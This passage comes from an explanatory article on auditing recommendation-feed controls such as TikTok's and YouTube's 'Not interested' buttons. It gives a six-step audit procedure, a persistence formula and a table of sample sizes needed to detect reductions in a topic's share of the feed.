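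An auditor who stopped measuring after a week would have missed most of this. The experiment also suggests that when an audit uses volunteers' own accounts, whatever the auditor gets them to watch or reject may keep shaping their feeds after the study ends.

### An audit procedure

An auditor could test a control in six steps.

1. Fix the target. Before starting, write down what the platform promises, choose a topic, and decide how to label videos. Check a sample of the labels by hand.
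2. Measure the noise. Run two accounts that do exactly the same thing and see how much their feeds differ.
3. Send one signal at a time. Start from copies of one account, or assign volunteers to groups at random. If the test accounts watch a video before pressing a button, the control accounts must watch it too.
4. Compare the accounts over the same period. If nothing seems to change, ask the platform for the accounts' data to see whether it recorded the signal.
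5. Stop, and measure the return. Leave some accounts idle and have others start watching the topic again, since the two answer different questions.
6. Repeat the audit with other topics, and again some months later.

The fifth step is hard because scrolling through a feed to inspect it sends new signals. The Northeastern team avoided this when checking their copied accounts by requesting the next 200 videos from TikTok's servers without reporting whether the account had watched them. The same method could show what an idle account would see a week or a month after its last "Not interested".

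A simple measure of how well a signal lasts is

share of the effect that remains = (control − after) / (control − during)

where each term is the topic's share of the feed. If cooking makes up 30% of the control account's feed, and 5% of the test account's feed during the signals and 15% a month later, then 15/25, or 60%, of the effect remains.

The smaller the reduction an auditor wants to be able to detect, the more videos the audit needs. The next table assumes that the topic fills 30% of the control feed and that the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the 99% confidence level, which the TikTok audit used.

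| Reduction caused by the signal | Videos needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 84%, like TikTok's "Not interested" for cooking | about 50 |
| 43%, like YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" | about 250 |
| 11%, like YouTube's "Not interested" | about 4,350 |

These figures are minimums because they treat every video as independent, so an auditor should spread the videos over many accounts. With two accounts that watch 200 videos each, an auditor can easily detect a button that works well, but would probably miss the effect of one as weak as YouTube's "Not interested" and could wrongly conclude that it does nothing.
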